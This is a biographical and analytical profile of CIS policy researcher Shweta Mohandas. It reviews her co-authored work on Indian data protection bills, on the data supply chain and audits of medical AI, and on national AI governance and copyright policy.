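# Shweta Mohandas: Technology Policy Researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society

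## Her career and publications at the Centre for Internet and Society

Shweta Mohandas is an Indian technology policy researcher. Since at least December 2017, she has published with the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), a non-profit research organisation with offices in Bengaluru and New Delhi. She writes about artificial intelligence, privacy and intellectual property, and about Indian policy on each. She played a leading part in two large CIS projects, one on voice interfaces and the other on the data behind medical AI in India and the audits that might check it. She has written most of her work with colleagues, so her own views can be hard to distinguish from theirs.

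### How CIS tries to influence policy

According to its 2022 conference programme, *Internet Researchers' Conference*, the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) works on digital accessibility for people with disabilities, access to knowledge, intellectual property, openness, internet governance, telecommunications reform, privacy and cyber-security. Krishna's staff page, *CIS Team*, last revised in June 2024, lists lawyers, engineers, designers and social scientists, as well as a separate team that works with Wikimedia volunteers.

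CIS tries to persuade policymakers through research reports, roundtables and written comments on draft laws. The two government bodies that matter most for its AI work are the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on national AI governance, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. NITI Aayog published a discussion paper on a national AI strategy in June 2018 and now has a Frontier Tech Hub. The hub's chief architect discusses India's AI plans in Singh and Ghosh's *India's AI Ambitions and the Road to Viksit Bharat* (2026).

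In 2018, MeitY asked the public to comment on a draft data protection bill. Mohandas and three others wrote CIS's response, *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2018). Another Indian group, the Internet Democracy Project, responded with *Is the fourth way going far enough?*, which gives general remarks followed by specific suggestions.

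In the work of the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS) on privacy law, the different methods informed one another. In 2013 CIS drafted a model law, the Citizens Privacy Bill, from a series of roundtables around India. Five years later a proposed Indian Privacy Code built on that draft, and CIS noted this with approval. In *Comments and Recommendations to the Indian Privacy Code, 2018*, Mohandas, Hickok and colleagues (2018) go through the new text section by section, describing the wording of each passage and then recommending a change. The recommendations can be as detailed as the first, a small edit to the preamble, which tied the growing need for privacy to "big data analytics". They wanted it to read "technologies such as big data analytics" so that it would cover other technologies too.

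The work can also be repetitive. When the government produced a new data protection bill in 2019, Mohandas again helped write CIS's response, *Comments and recommendations to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020). A parliamentary committee spent nearly two years on that bill and came back with another version. *CIS Comments and Recommendations on the Data Protection Bill, 2021* (Bedi and Mohandas, 2022) updated the earlier comments to match. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023. Mohandas said in Creative Commons' *Meet the CC Summit Presenter* (2021) that the hardest part of her job was waiting for government policies, or else the speed at which some of them go through.

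In January 2023, Mohandas and her colleague Pallavi Bedi joined an online session that the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, had organised to prepare a joint submission on the Unified Health Interface. The National Health Authority had published a consultation paper on the scheme, according to *Internet Governance Main*, a list of the Centre for Internet and Society's posts.

These documents are good evidence of what CIS asked for. Finding out whether a ministry adopted any of it would require comparing successive drafts.

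### Job titles and public roles

Mohandas has been a Policy Officer for most of the time on record. She used that title in Mozilla Festival's *Shweta Mohandas* (2021), a speaker profile from March 2021, and still had it at the time of nasscom's *Expert Lightning Talk* (2024), a ten-minute slot on 21 November 2024 at a conference of India's technology trade association. Creative Commons called her a Researcher in September 2021, but that probably wasn't a change of job, since Krishna lists her under the heading "Researchers" and calls her a Policy Officer in the entry itself.

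None of these biographies gives her education or the date she joined CIS, although Krishna gives degrees for many of her colleagues. Her earliest known signed text for CIS is dated 16 December 2017, the same year as a CIS roundtable on AI in healthcare. She signed responses to national AI policy in 2018 and 2025. No newer title and no signed text from 2026 turns up under her name, so it is unclear whether she still works there.

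Her biographies may not reflect what she was working on when they appeared. CIS used nearly the same few lines about her in the May 2022 conference programme and on the June 2024 staff page, both of which said she was "currently" researching voice technologies. By June 2024 the voice study was finished and she was working on health data.

Mohandas told Creative Commons that her proudest achievement was a place on the 2020 list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics". Lighthouse3, which publishes the list, named only some of the hundred women in its announcement, and Mohandas was not among them. The full list came out in a separate report, so the omission doesn't contradict her claim, but the claim rests on her own word.

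Mohandas was also on the eight-person team that organised the fifth Internet Researchers' Conference, a series CIS started in 2016 to bring together people who study the internet in India. The 2022 conference ran from 25 to 27 May, online for the first time, and its theme was the home. Its twelve sessions, chosen through a vote among the people who had proposed sessions and an outside review, covered topics from food delivery during the pandemic to internet shutdowns. Mohandas did not present a session. The Internet Society Foundation and a feminist research network of the Association for Progressive Communications supported the conference.

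### Colleagues, projects and funders

Her early work at CIS was mostly with Elonnai Hickok and Amber Sinha. Both co-wrote the 2018 and 2020 submissions on privacy and worked on Paul, Hickok and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Industry in India*, a report from about January 2018. Mohandas did the report's "ecosystem mapping" with Hickok and Sidharth Ray. They went through news items, company websites, academic articles, industry reports and interviews to find out who was building, funding, studying or regulating medical AI in India, then sorted the products by what they did. Pranav M Bidare, a research assistant on the report, later edited the July 2018 comments on the data protection bill and sat on the 2022 conference team with Mohandas.

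Saumyaa Naidu, a design researcher, laid out the 2018 health report and then became Mohandas's closest partner on the voice study. They and their colleagues invited developers, designers and researchers to take part in the study, with Mohandas as the contact. The others on that first team were Puthiya Purayil Sneha, who studies digital cultures and access to knowledge, and Sumandro Chattapadhyay. The main report in *Making Voices Heard* lists five researchers, including Mohandas and Naidu. Mohandas wrote one of the two shorter papers that came with it, a policy brief, and Naidu wrote the other, a design brief, with Mohandas among its reviewers and editors. Mohandas also took the project to audiences abroad, facilitating a session on it at Mozilla Festival in 2021, where Chattapadhyay was the speaker, and presenting it at the Creative Commons summit that September.

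The Mozilla Corporation, which makes the Firefox browser, funded the voice study. Mozilla also runs Common Voice, which collects speech recordings for anyone to use, and the CIS team planned to interview the people behind it. Mozilla had a stake in the subject too, since one of the topics in Mohandas's brief is the need for voice data in Indian languages. These ties are relevant when reading the findings, though they don't show that Mozilla steered them.

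Amrita Sengupta led the health data project. Sengupta, V. M. and colleagues announced it in *Unpacking Algorithmic Infrastructures* (December 2023), with a grant from the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab. The finished study is *AI for Healthcare* (2024), with Sengupta as principal investigator, Mohandas as co-principal investigator and Sneha among the four other authors. An outside firm, INJ Partners, collected the data. IBM sells AI systems, so the funder again has commercial ties, and the team printed a notice that the lab's support does not mean it endorses their views. Sengupta has since left CIS for a research fellowship at the CyberBRICS project, according to the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi.

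Her colleague Bedi, a lawyer who works on privacy, co-wrote the data protection comments of 2020 and 2022 and helped with the health study. Another colleague, Anubha Sinha (a different person from Amber Sinha), covers copyright for CIS and follows the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Mohandas's 2023 notes from WIPO's copyright committee are also about copyright.

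### Main publications

Several of the dates below come from *Shweta Mohandas*, her author page at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), which isn't fully reliable. It lists her comments on the Telecommunications Bill 2023 under 31 December 2020, which must be a mistake. Its June 2022 date for the voice study is also a little doubtful, because Mohandas was already asking people to read the report in September 2021. The children's data article, Mohandas and Kundu's *Nothing to Kid About* (2022), first appeared in the *Indian Journal of Law and Technology*, and the date here is for the CIS repost.

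| Date | Publication | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| About January 2018 | Paul and colleagues, on AI in Indian healthcare | Ecosystem mapper, with two others |
| 20 July 2018 | Mohandas and colleagues, on the Indian Privacy Code | Co-author, first of four |
| 28 July 2018 | Sinha and colleagues, on the 2018 data protection bill | Co-author, third of four |
| 31 July 2019 | Article on the privacy policies of Indian fintech companies | On her author page |
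| 5 December 2019 | First post on the voice interface project | On her author page |
| 20 February 2020 | Sinha and colleagues, on the 2019 data protection bill | Co-author, fourth of five |
| 17 September 2021 | Guide to writing privacy policies under the 2019 bill | On her author page |
| 14 February 2022 | Bedi and Mohandas, on the 2021 data protection bill | Co-author |
| 10 March 2022 | Mohandas and Kundu, on children's data | Co-author, named first |
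| 27 June 2022 | Mohandas and colleagues, the full voice interface report | First of five researchers |
| Undated | Mohandas, the policy brief on voice interfaces | Sole author |
| February 2023 | Post on the Unified Health Interface submission | Co-author, with Bedi |
| April 2023 | Notes on three days of WIPO's copyright committee | On her author page |
| 10 July 2023 | Comparison of health data policies in the EU and India | On her author page |
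| Undated (filed under 2020 in error) | Comments on the Telecommunications Bill 2023 | On her author page |
| 22 December 2023 | Sengupta and colleagues, announcing the health data project | Co-author, one of six |
| November 2024 | Sengupta and colleagues, on data and audits in medical AI | Co-principal investigator |

### Which views are hers

Mohandas's author page includes collaborative work such as *Making Voices Heard*, which had five researchers. The clearest case of sole authorship is the policy brief on voice interfaces, for which CIS credits "Research and Writing" to her alone. She had a research assistant, two reviewers and research input from Chattapadhyay, but she is responsible for the brief's argument.

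Joint work should be credited to every named author, since byline order is of little help in working out who did what. The six names on the 2023 health announcement and the five on the 2020 submission are in alphabetical order by first name. Mohandas is listed first, out of alphabetical order, on the Indian Privacy Code comments, which may mean that she led the drafting or only that she posted the file. The 2018 health report credits the mapping and the writing separately. Mohandas and two others are responsible for the map of companies and products, while Yesha Paul, Hickok, Amber Sinha and Udbhav Tiwari are responsible for the report's arguments.

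The comments on the data protection bills, which Mohandas helped to write and put her name to, set out CIS's own positions. CIS published them under titles such as "The Centre for Internet and Society's comments and recommendations". Under the voice project's call for participants, CIS printed a notice that views on the page belong to the individual authors, and that CIS does not share them unless it has said so or a reader could reasonably infer that it does. That notice suits a blog post, but a reader of the bill comments would surely infer that CIS shares the views in them. Mohandas presumably agreed with most of what they contain, though a group text can involve a good deal of compromise that readers don't see.

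### Attention from outside

Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, cited her work in a 2020 paper. Most of the other visible interest has come as invitations to speak, mostly about the health study. Mohandas presented that study at the nasscom conference in New Delhi eight days before CIS released it, judging by the date on the release post by Sengupta, Mohandas and colleagues (2024). Sengupta spoke about it on the Centre for Communication Governance's podcast, and again in February 2025 at the Partnership on AI's *PAI Partner Roundtable* (2025), an hour-long online event. These invitations show that people in the field wanted to hear about the study, but they are weaker evidence than citations that anyone has built on it, and CIS already belonged to the Partnership on AI, a network of organisations.

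## AI in Indian healthcare: the case for better data and for audits

Mohandas's work on medical AI began with a meeting that CIS held in Bengaluru on 30 November 2017, where doctors, health startups and think tanks discussed AI in Indian healthcare. Mohandas (2017) reported the participants' views in *AI and Healthcare in India*, so any consensus she records there is theirs and not necessarily her own.

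Some participants already used AI. They described chatbots for people with mental health problems, software that monitored patients in intensive care, and IBM's Watson system for cancer. They mostly liked these tools, but worried about data, bias and liability. India had little open medical data, which made it hard for startups to build products for Indian patients. Participants thought the software itself was unbiased but would pick up the biases of the people who entered the records. Developers can also introduce bias when they choose what a model should predict. If a glitch or a data entry mistake led to the wrong treatment, only the doctor faced liability.

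Participants agreed that AI should assist doctors but should not replace them or diagnose patients. The startups also complained that clinical trials could take so long that a product would be obsolete by the time it was approved.

CIS's industry report, for which Mohandas helped map the companies and products, came out a few weeks later. Paul and colleagues sorted the products into three groups: descriptive AI finds patterns in past data, such as fractures in scans; predictive AI estimates what will happen next, such as a heart attack; and prescriptive AI suggests a treatment. They too found a shortage of clean, representative data. But they thought AI seemed to be narrowing economic gaps, because most Indian projects were aimed at rural or poor patients. They based this on a review of products, reports and news items, which is better evidence of whom products are meant for than of whom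 they reach.

### The 2024 study and its sample

By 2024 CIS had become more sceptical. Sengupta and colleagues wanted to learn how Indian organisations build and use medical AI, and whether anyone audits it. An AI audit is a structured check of a system's data, performance, effects or compliance, by its maker or an outsider. India had too few audits to study directly, so the team examined the "data supply chain", the path that data takes through an AI system. Its four stages are sourcing the data, processing it, developing the model and deploying it. Different people tend to handle each stage. For example, a community health worker may collect information in a village, and a company elsewhere may train a model on it.

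Between January and April 2024, an outside firm ran three web surveys for the team, covering 150 medical professionals, 175 people from healthcare institutions and 175 from technology companies. The team also interviewed 18 people, including doctors, company staff, academics and officials. It looked for patient groups working on AI or on digital health records but didn't find any.

The firm recruited only people who understood healthcare AI and had some part in researching, developing or deploying it. This was sensible for an exploratory study, because a random sample of Indian doctors would have included many with nothing to say about training data. But the percentages therefore describe people who already work with AI, not Indian medicine as a whole. Private care is also heavily represented. Of the medical professionals, 74% practised in private facilities and 31% in public ones (some did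 both), and only 1% of the institutional respondents worked at community health centres or clinics.

Hospitals in general probably check their data less than these respondents do. Sengupta and colleagues cite a January 2022 press report that 60–70% of mid-sized and large Indian hospitals lacked adequate systems for storing digital records or controlling access to them.

The answers are also self-reported, and some look too good. When asked in the surveys how they verify their data, 0% of companies and 0% of institutions said they don't verify it at all. Respondents may well have given the answer they thought a responsible organisation should give, a risk the team acknowledges.

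### From data sourcing to deployment

About half of each group used a roughly equal mix of open and proprietary data. Around 44% of institutions and of medical professionals used open data from Europe or from countries such as the US. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that Indian medical AI relies heavily on data from rich countries, and that models trained on it may misjudge Indian patients. One doctor they interviewed said that an oxygen saturation reading of 90% can be normal for a patient with lung disease, so a model that treats it as high will be biased.

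The worry is reasonable, but the survey supports it less well than the team suggests. In the survey, 50% of professionals and 48% of technology companies said they use public sources "such as" TensorFlow, Google Images, SSRN and Google Scholar, which the team also counts as a sign of foreign dependence. The survey offered these very different sources as a single option. TensorFlow is a software library with a catalogue of datasets, Google Images is a picture search, and SSRN and Google Scholar are places to find research papers. A doctor who reads papers on Google Scholar and an engineer who trains a model on American scans could both have chosen that option.

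The 44% figure is more reliable, because that option explicitly mentioned foreign data. But it comes from institutions and professionals, and most institutions buy their AI from someone else. Among technology companies, which build much of it, open foreign data was not among the top three sources, so at most 37% can have chosen it. In interviews, an academic said the public datasets their group used were mostly European and American, while an executive at a diagnostics startup said most training data came from India. How much of the AI in Indian hospitals was trained on data from foreign patients is still unknown.

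**Processing.** About 70% of technology companies said they check for imbalanced datasets, in which some categories have far more examples than others, compared with 36% of institutions. If 95 of every 100 scans show healthy lungs, a model that labels every scan healthy will be 95% accurate but miss every sick patient.

Only 36% of the institutions said they check for imbalance, but 67% said they try to "de-bias" their data to help under-represented social groups. So at least 31% say they correct for bias without checking for imbalance. They may have taken imbalance to refer to diseases and bias to refer to castes or income groups, or some may have claimed a practice because it sounded right. Either way, the 67% is weak evidence that hospitals remove bias.

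Privacy measures were more common, with 86% of institutions and 78% of companies saying they anonymise personal information. Sengupta and colleagues think much of this effort does no more than meet compliance and liability requirements.

**Model development.** Only 26% of the technology companies work with doctors on AI, and 31% work with medical research institutions, while 78% work with other technology companies. Among respondents who develop or test AI, only 25% had spent more than five years working on AI and healthcare together.

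Doctors could make up for some of this by telling developers what goes wrong, but few do so directly. Of the 150 medical professionals, 82 (55%) said they give regular feedback on the AI systems they use. About 33 of those 82 (40%) speak directly to the developer, which is 22% of the whole sample. More of them (74%) mentioned taking part in research, which can be useful but is a slow way to report that a tool keeps mislabelling scans. One cancer diagnosis startup gets feedback directly from doctors, who send it the cases that its software got wrong, and it retrains its algorithms on them.

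This is probably the strongest part of the study, because people can say fairly reliably whom they work with, whereas they may interpret "de-biasing" in very different ways. The sample consists of people involved in AI, so contact between doctors and developers is likely to be rarer elsewhere.

Some 74% of institutions get their AI systems from outside vendors such as startups and technology companies, and 11% build their own (respondents could give more than one answer). A hospital that buys a finished product may not know what data went into it or who should be in charge of it. An executive at an international health technology company said hospitals were unsure whether the chief administrative officer or the chief technology officer was responsible for the purchase, and how to recover the cost from patients.

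Among medical professionals, 47% found it challenging to fit AI into their clinical work, and 57% named a lack of training as an important problem. Some interviewees said that medical colleges still teach students to take notes by hand. Doctors and developers were still asking who would be liable for an AI error, more than six years after the roundtable raised the question.

AI products have changed a great deal since April 2024, so the figures on use are likely to be out of date.

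### Audits and audit-washing

Only 7% of the technology companies reported "regular security audits and vulnerability assessments" of their AI systems. This figure covers only security, and a company could pass a security audit with a model that works badly for women. The study has no clear figure for how many organisations audit their AI for accuracy or bias. The survey questions combined "reviews, evaluations, and audits" because people in the field use the words interchangeably. One interviewee who advises governments on digital health preferred to talk about validating a model before anyone uses it on patients.

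Sengupta and colleagues describe a published method for a full audit, the Medical Algorithmic Audit. The auditors first write down what the system is for and what effect it should have. They map how it works and where it enters a patient's care, list the ways it could fail, and rank those failures by risk. Then they collect the model, if they can get it, along with the data and any earlier evaluations. They look for patterns in the model's errors, test it on subgroups of patients, and try to make it fail. Finally, they recommend changes to the software or to clinical practice, such as having a person check certain results, and plan the next audit.

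Deciding who should do the audits is harder. In an internal audit, the company examines its own system or picks the auditor. Internal auditors can see the code and talk to the developers, and managers are more likely to act on what they find. But the company also decides what to examine and whether to publish the results, and an employee who finds something embarrassing may fear retaliation. External auditors are freer to examine what the company would rather leave alone, but they may not see the algorithm, and without a legal mandate nobody has to act on their findings. Indian medical research guidelines from 2023 suggest both kinds of audit at different stages, but the guidelines are voluntary.

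Either kind of audit can turn into audit-washing, where an organisation uses a weak or cosmetic audit to give false assurance that its system is sound. Suppose a company tests a chest X-ray tool on images from the same hospitals that supplied its training data, and announces that the tool has passed an independent audit. Even if that is true, a rural clinic can't learn from it how the tool will perform there. The announcement may even do harm, because a clinic that would otherwise have been cautious may rely on the audit.

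To reduce this risk, Sengupta and colleagues want companies to document their internal audits, publish the outcomes, and disclose some information about their models and training data so that outsiders can look for flaws. They also recommend a common audit standard, which could come from the government, the medical profession or an independent board, and better training for auditors. An executive at a large Indian technology company complained that the auditors who visit "have no idea about the technology".

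There is little evidence that audits would help, as the team acknowledges. Practices varied so much that the team could not judge how effective AI audits are, so it relied mainly on existing literature for their benefits and risks. Its surveys and interviews do show that data practices are uneven and that developers seldom hear from doctors. These findings are reasons to want some kind of check, but they don't show that an audit would catch the problems or what it would cost. The team also warns that a full audit could be a heavy burden for hospitals that already struggle to afford the software.

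They also recommend a standard policy for sharing health data and, ideally, separate staff to enter it. They mention a district hospital in Uttar Pradesh that created more than 2,000 digital health IDs in a day. At first it had no data entry operators, so existing staff did the work. They want hospitals' contracts with AI firms to provide for regular feedback. They also want public money to reach public hospitals and to pay for maintenance as well as development.

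According to the Centre for Internet and Society's summary of the study, the government could amend existing regulations to cover AI even if a general AI law is still under debate. This limited change has a precedent from 2020, when the government extended its medical device rules to software for purposes such as diagnosis and patient monitoring, although it remains unclear how many AI systems the definition covers. Amendment is faster than writing a new law and uses regulators that already exist, but a system that fits none of the old categories could go unregulated.

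### The case against waiting

India has about 7 doctors for every 10,000 people, against a world average of about 17. These figures, which Sengupta and colleagues give in their introduction, are also the best argument against too much caution. Where a district has no radiologist, the alternative to an imperfect AI reading of an X-ray may be no reading at all. Delaying AI tools for a year to carry out audits and build better datasets would then leave some patients undiagnosed.

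The government leans towards this view in the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026), known as SAHI. The ministry expects AI to ease staff shortages by doing paperwork and helping with triage, and to bring specialist expertise to places that lack it. One of the strategy's seven principles, adapted from the national AI guidelines, is "Innovation over Restraint": other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before caution. The ministry cites an AI tool that analyses coughs for signs of tuberculosis, which health workers have used to screen more than 160,000 people. It credits the tool with raising case detection by 12–16%.

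Some of the government's other evidence is weaker. The ministry says that more than 282 million consultations on eSanjeevani, the public telemedicine service, have used AI-generated suggestions of possible diagnoses. The Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same total, but puts the number aided by AI-recommended diagnoses at 12 million, or about 4%. The bureau also reports a 27% fall in bad outcomes among tuberculosis patients after a tool for predicting such outcomes went into use nationwide. Without a comparison group, it's impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the tool rather than other changes in tuberculosis care.

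On paper, the ministry agrees with much of what CIS asked for. It wants training data that represents India's population, oversight that includes audits and is stricter for riskier systems, monitoring after deployment, and clear rules on who is liable. When the health minister, J. P. Nadda, launched the strategy, he said that AI must assist doctors, not replace them, NDTV reported. Participants in the 2017 roundtable had reached the same conclusion, but they would have kept AI out of diagnosis altogether. SAHI, however, is non-binding guidance. The committee behind it included a Google executive and the president of a health industry body but no representative of a patient group, although the ministry says it consulted civil society.

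Nadda launched a second project, BODH, on the same day, 17 February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed the benchmarking platform with the National Health Authority, according to Ashoka University's *A National Strategy Takes Shape* (2026). Developers can have their models evaluated on real-world health data without the data's owners handing it over, according to New Kerala's *Union Minister JP Nadda to launch SAHI and BODH initiative* (2026). This could partly address CIS's concern about foreign data, because where a model was trained matters less if someone can measure how well it works on Indian patients. However, a benchmark covers less than an audit. It can measure a model's accuracy on stored records, but not whether a tired doctor in a crowded clinic accepts its mistakes.

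Naik and Reddy (2025), in *A framework for the governance of AI in healthcare for India*, propose that the government's role should depend on how AI is being used. They place each use on a grid, with public interest on one axis and commercial interest on the other. Where both are high, as in drug discovery, companies will build the tools anyway, so the government should concentrate on transparency and accountability, for example through outside audits. Where public interest is high but commercial interest is low, as with diseases of the poor, the government should offer funding or promise to buy the product. Where commercial interest is high and public interest is low, it should mainly regulate. Where both are low, as with some rare diseases, it should make market entry easier while still protecting patients.

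They then break each use into tasks and ask whether AI will replace people, help them or do something new in the next 10 years, the following 10 and beyond. In medical imaging, they expect AI to speed up image processing and diagnosis within a decade, while people continue to prepare patients.

The grid is useful because it separates cases that a single audit policy would lump together. Its weakness is that someone has to decide where each application goes. Naik and Reddy first list medical imaging as high on both axes. Later they say it is of low public interest in cities, where specialists are plentiful, while in rural areas the government may need to deploy it actively. That seems right, but it means the same software could need different treatment in a city hospital and a rural one nearby.

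Like CIS, they want Indian training data. They also doubt that keeping a human in charge is enough, since doctors can come to trust the machine and ignore evidence that it is wrong. They propose redesigning the work and training the staff. That doubt is a problem for the roundtable's view that the doctor should simply have the final say.

The disagreement is mostly about what should happen while the evidence is still poor. Sengupta and colleagues would first ask whether a problem needs AI or whether something cheaper would do, and they want enforceable checks. The ministry assumes that AI will help and relies on guidance. Naik and Reddy want the government to promote some tools and mainly regulate others.

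Better evidence could settle much of this. The most useful would be trials in understaffed clinics that compare patients' health with and without a given tool, because they would measure how much delay harms patients. BODH could help by publishing how accurate models are for different groups of Indian patients. Somebody also needs to compare audited systems with similar unaudited ones and record how long the audits took. If an audit takes a few weeks and catches serious errors, the shortage of doctors is a poor reason to skip it. If it takes years, as the startups feared in 2017 that clinical trials would, the ministry's case for not waiting becomes much stronger, at least for low-risk tools in places with no specialist.

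## India's national AI policy: her criticisms and the government's approach

Mohandas has co-written three responses to national AI policy, two in June 2018 and one in March 2025. The AI Task Force, an expert group set up by the commerce ministry, released its report on 21 March 2018. NITI Aayog released its discussion paper on 4 June, according to *Welcome AI!*, a post by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in. CIS responded to the NITI Aayog paper on 13 June and to the Task Force report on 27 June.

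### The two responses of 2018

The Task Force's main proposal was a National Artificial Intelligence Mission, a central agency with Rs 1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) over five years to coordinate research and support startups. Hickok, Mohandas and Barooah (2018) welcomed it in *The AI Task Force Report* because government work on AI had been fragmented and public money would encourage more research. They also liked the Task Force's attention to people with disabilities.

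Hickok and colleagues mostly criticized the Task Force for what it had left out. The Task Force wanted AI in healthcare but did not mention that there was no suitable system for certifying it. It wanted liability rules for certain kinds of machine but did not say who has a duty of care when an automated decision goes wrong. It suggested checking AI for bias without explaining how AI could worsen bias by caste or gender. It also did not distinguish between public and private uses of AI, although Hickok and colleagues thought the government should be more accountable because it has more power over citizens.

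The Task Force treated Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, as an asset for AI. It expected Aadhaar to create jobs in data collection and supply reliable Indian data, and it thought the law already protected that data well enough. Building a national plan on Aadhaar was risky because the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether the system was constitutional.

Eleven of the Task Force's 18 members came from AI research or industry. The others were three civil servants, two people from finance, a health researcher and an intellectual property specialist. Nobody came from civil society, and only two members were women. The Task Force released its report quietly and did not ask for public comments.

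Mohandas and eight other CIS authors responded to NITI Aayog's discussion paper in *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper* (Abraham, Hickok and colleagues, 2018). They thought NITI Aayog dealt with ethics in more detail than the Task Force had, but complained that it had not asked for comments either.

NITI Aayog wanted to develop rules for each sector with industry. Abraham and colleagues warned against relying too much on self-regulation, because India had no strong industry bodies to enforce it. They pointed to an expert group's proposal for co-regulating privacy, in which industry would write binding standards and a privacy commissioner would approve and enforce them. They also wanted NITI Aayog to consider amending each sector's existing rules, as the 2024 health study later proposed for medical AI.

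They wanted outsiders to be able to audit AI systems used by the government, especially those that affect fundamental rights. They thought explanations of how a system works would not always be enough, and outsiders would sometimes need the source code. They also asked for human rights impact assessments of all autonomous AI, a human in the loop wherever there are serious risks to safety or rights, and compulsory kill switches for AI that controls moving machines.

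The proposal for impact assessments was the least developed of these. Abraham and colleagues did not say who would carry out the assessments or what would happen if a system did badly. The phrase "all autonomous AI" would also now cover many harmless office tools.

Both responses were sceptical of software patents. The Task Force wanted stronger intellectual property rights without saying which ones, and NITI Aayog called the existing regime "unattractive". Indian patent law excludes algorithms, and Hickok and colleagues defended its high threshold for computer-related inventions as a way to reward only real innovation. Abraham and colleagues added that there was no historical evidence that developers need patents to create AI, and that widespread patenting could shut out smaller companies. They preferred schemes such as compensatory liability, where others may use an invention if they pay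 its creator. Neither response addressed the usual counterargument that small companies need patents to stop larger ones from copying their inventions.

### The comments of March 2025

A MeitY subcommittee published a draft report on AI governance for comment on 6 January 2025. Mohandas, Sengupta and Sinha (2025) replied on 6 March in *The Centre for Internet and Society’s comments and recommendations*.

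They asked the subcommittee, which had chosen not to define AI, to set out the scope at the start, since AI systems do very different things. They wanted more emphasis on keeping humans in the loop. They also asked why the subcommittee divided the life of an AI system into "development, deployment and diffusion", when most published accounts use other stages.

The subcommittee had drawn its principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Mohandas and colleagues suggested mapping the principles published by international bodies and civil society, then choosing the ones that matter most for India. They were particularly worried that "digital by design" governance could exclude people who cannot read or get online.

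They had similar doubts about the "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into the technology itself. For example, a system might refuse to release personal data without the person's electronic consent. They wanted the government first to check whether central and state bodies could run such systems, and to strengthen existing institutions. Their main example was a programme in Andhra Pradesh that put land records on a blockchain. It had some success, but it weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people.

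They also questioned whether generative AI was good enough for use in India, citing a 2024 report that ChatGPT had failed some questions from the civil services exam. That example is probably obsolete, but their concern about the quality of Indian data, which they based on the health study, is harder to dismiss.

Before the government added techno-legal measures, they wanted it to map existing laws and find out whether regulators could apply them to AI. In healthcare, they said, some rules duplicate each other or don't refer to each other. They asked the same question about competition law, which would have to deal with chips, computing power and data as well as models.

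The subcommittee wanted ministries to coordinate with each other, supported by a technical secretariat inside MeitY. Mohandas and her colleagues agreed, but didn't think coordination within government would be enough to manage the risks. A credit scoring system can wrongly reject people, and a diagnostic tool can misdiagnose them. Both make predictions, but they cause different harms and need different tests. Mohandas and her colleagues wanted the secretariat's officials to have autonomy. To reduce the risk of industry capture, they suggested a cap on the share of industry representatives, full disclosure of experts' affiliations, and members from civil society.

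The subcommittee also proposed a database of AI incidents. Mohandas and colleagues pointed out that an incident is a harm that has already happened, so a database can't replace a risk assessment before deployment. Public bodies, which the subcommittee expected to report incidents, often use systems built by others and may not understand how those systems fail. The government would also have to decide whose risks count, since a company that loses clients and a patient who is refused insurance have very different problems. They suggested starting with risks that researchers and civil society had already identified, and opening the database to both groups.

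They praised the subcommittee for applying transparency to the government as well as companies, and suggested audits as a further check. In support, they cited the health survey, in which 77% of healthcare institutions and 64% of technology companies said they audited or evaluated their data privacy and security measures. This suggests that such checks are practical, but doesn't show that they work. An opponent of an AI law could also cite it as evidence that organisations already check themselves without one.

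Besides audits, they wanted people affected by AI to have rights and a way to seek redress. They also asked what had become of the Digital India Act, a proposed replacement for the Information Technology Act (IT Act) of 2000, because a new law would make much of the subcommittee's legal analysis out of date.

### Copyright and AI training

The subcommittee thought the exceptions in Indian copyright law were too narrow to cover commercial research, or even non-profit research by institutions. Mohandas and colleagues called the presumption that AI training infringes copyright "premature and unfounded". They argued that although copyright owners control the copying and storage of their work, it is not obvious that their rights apply to training, because training makes "non-expressive" use of the work, roughly meaning that nobody reads the copy for what the author wrote. They also argued that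 the law's "fair dealing" exception is more open-ended than the exceptions around it. It covers private or personal use, including research, of any work except a computer program.

The weak point is "private or personal use", an odd description of a company training a commercial model. Perhaps for this reason, they also recommended new exceptions if India wants to build its own large models. These exceptions could vary with the type of work and the public interest in using it. They asked only for a public consultation on whether AI output can have copyright. Anubha Sinha is CIS's copyright specialist, so the copyright part may be largely hers.

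The Delhi High Court has since taken a similar view. On 24 July 2026 it refused interim relief to Asian News International, a news agency suing OpenAI, according to Nadkarni's August 2026 newsletter column, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. The court found at this preliminary stage that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of the agency's work for training. The final ruling could still differ.

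### The government's case

In July 2025, MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by IIT Madras professor Balaraman Ravindran, to review the public comments and write the final text. MeitY released the committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh et al., 2025) that November.

The committee mainly aims to use AI for economic growth and inclusion, and it wants to avoid burdensome rules while the industry is young. It would regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. It argues that existing laws cover many harms. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code apply to impersonation with deepfakes, and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies to training on personal data without consent. It therefore sees no need for a separate AI law "at this stage". It does want an urgent review of existing laws to find gaps, for example to check whether the ban on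 prenatal sex selection covers AI that reads scans.

The committee adapted its seven principles from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank:

- trust
- people first
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- understandable by design
- safety, resilience and sustainability

The third principle applies only when other things are equal, so as written it is just a tie-breaker. The committee doesn't explain how a regulator would know when other things are equal.

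Companies would mostly follow voluntary codes and standards, with rewards such as public recognition and access to "sandboxes", where they can test products with some legal immunity. The committee expects this to produce evidence for later rules and says some voluntary measures may become compulsory as the industry matures. Liability would depend on a company's role, the level of risk and how much care it took.

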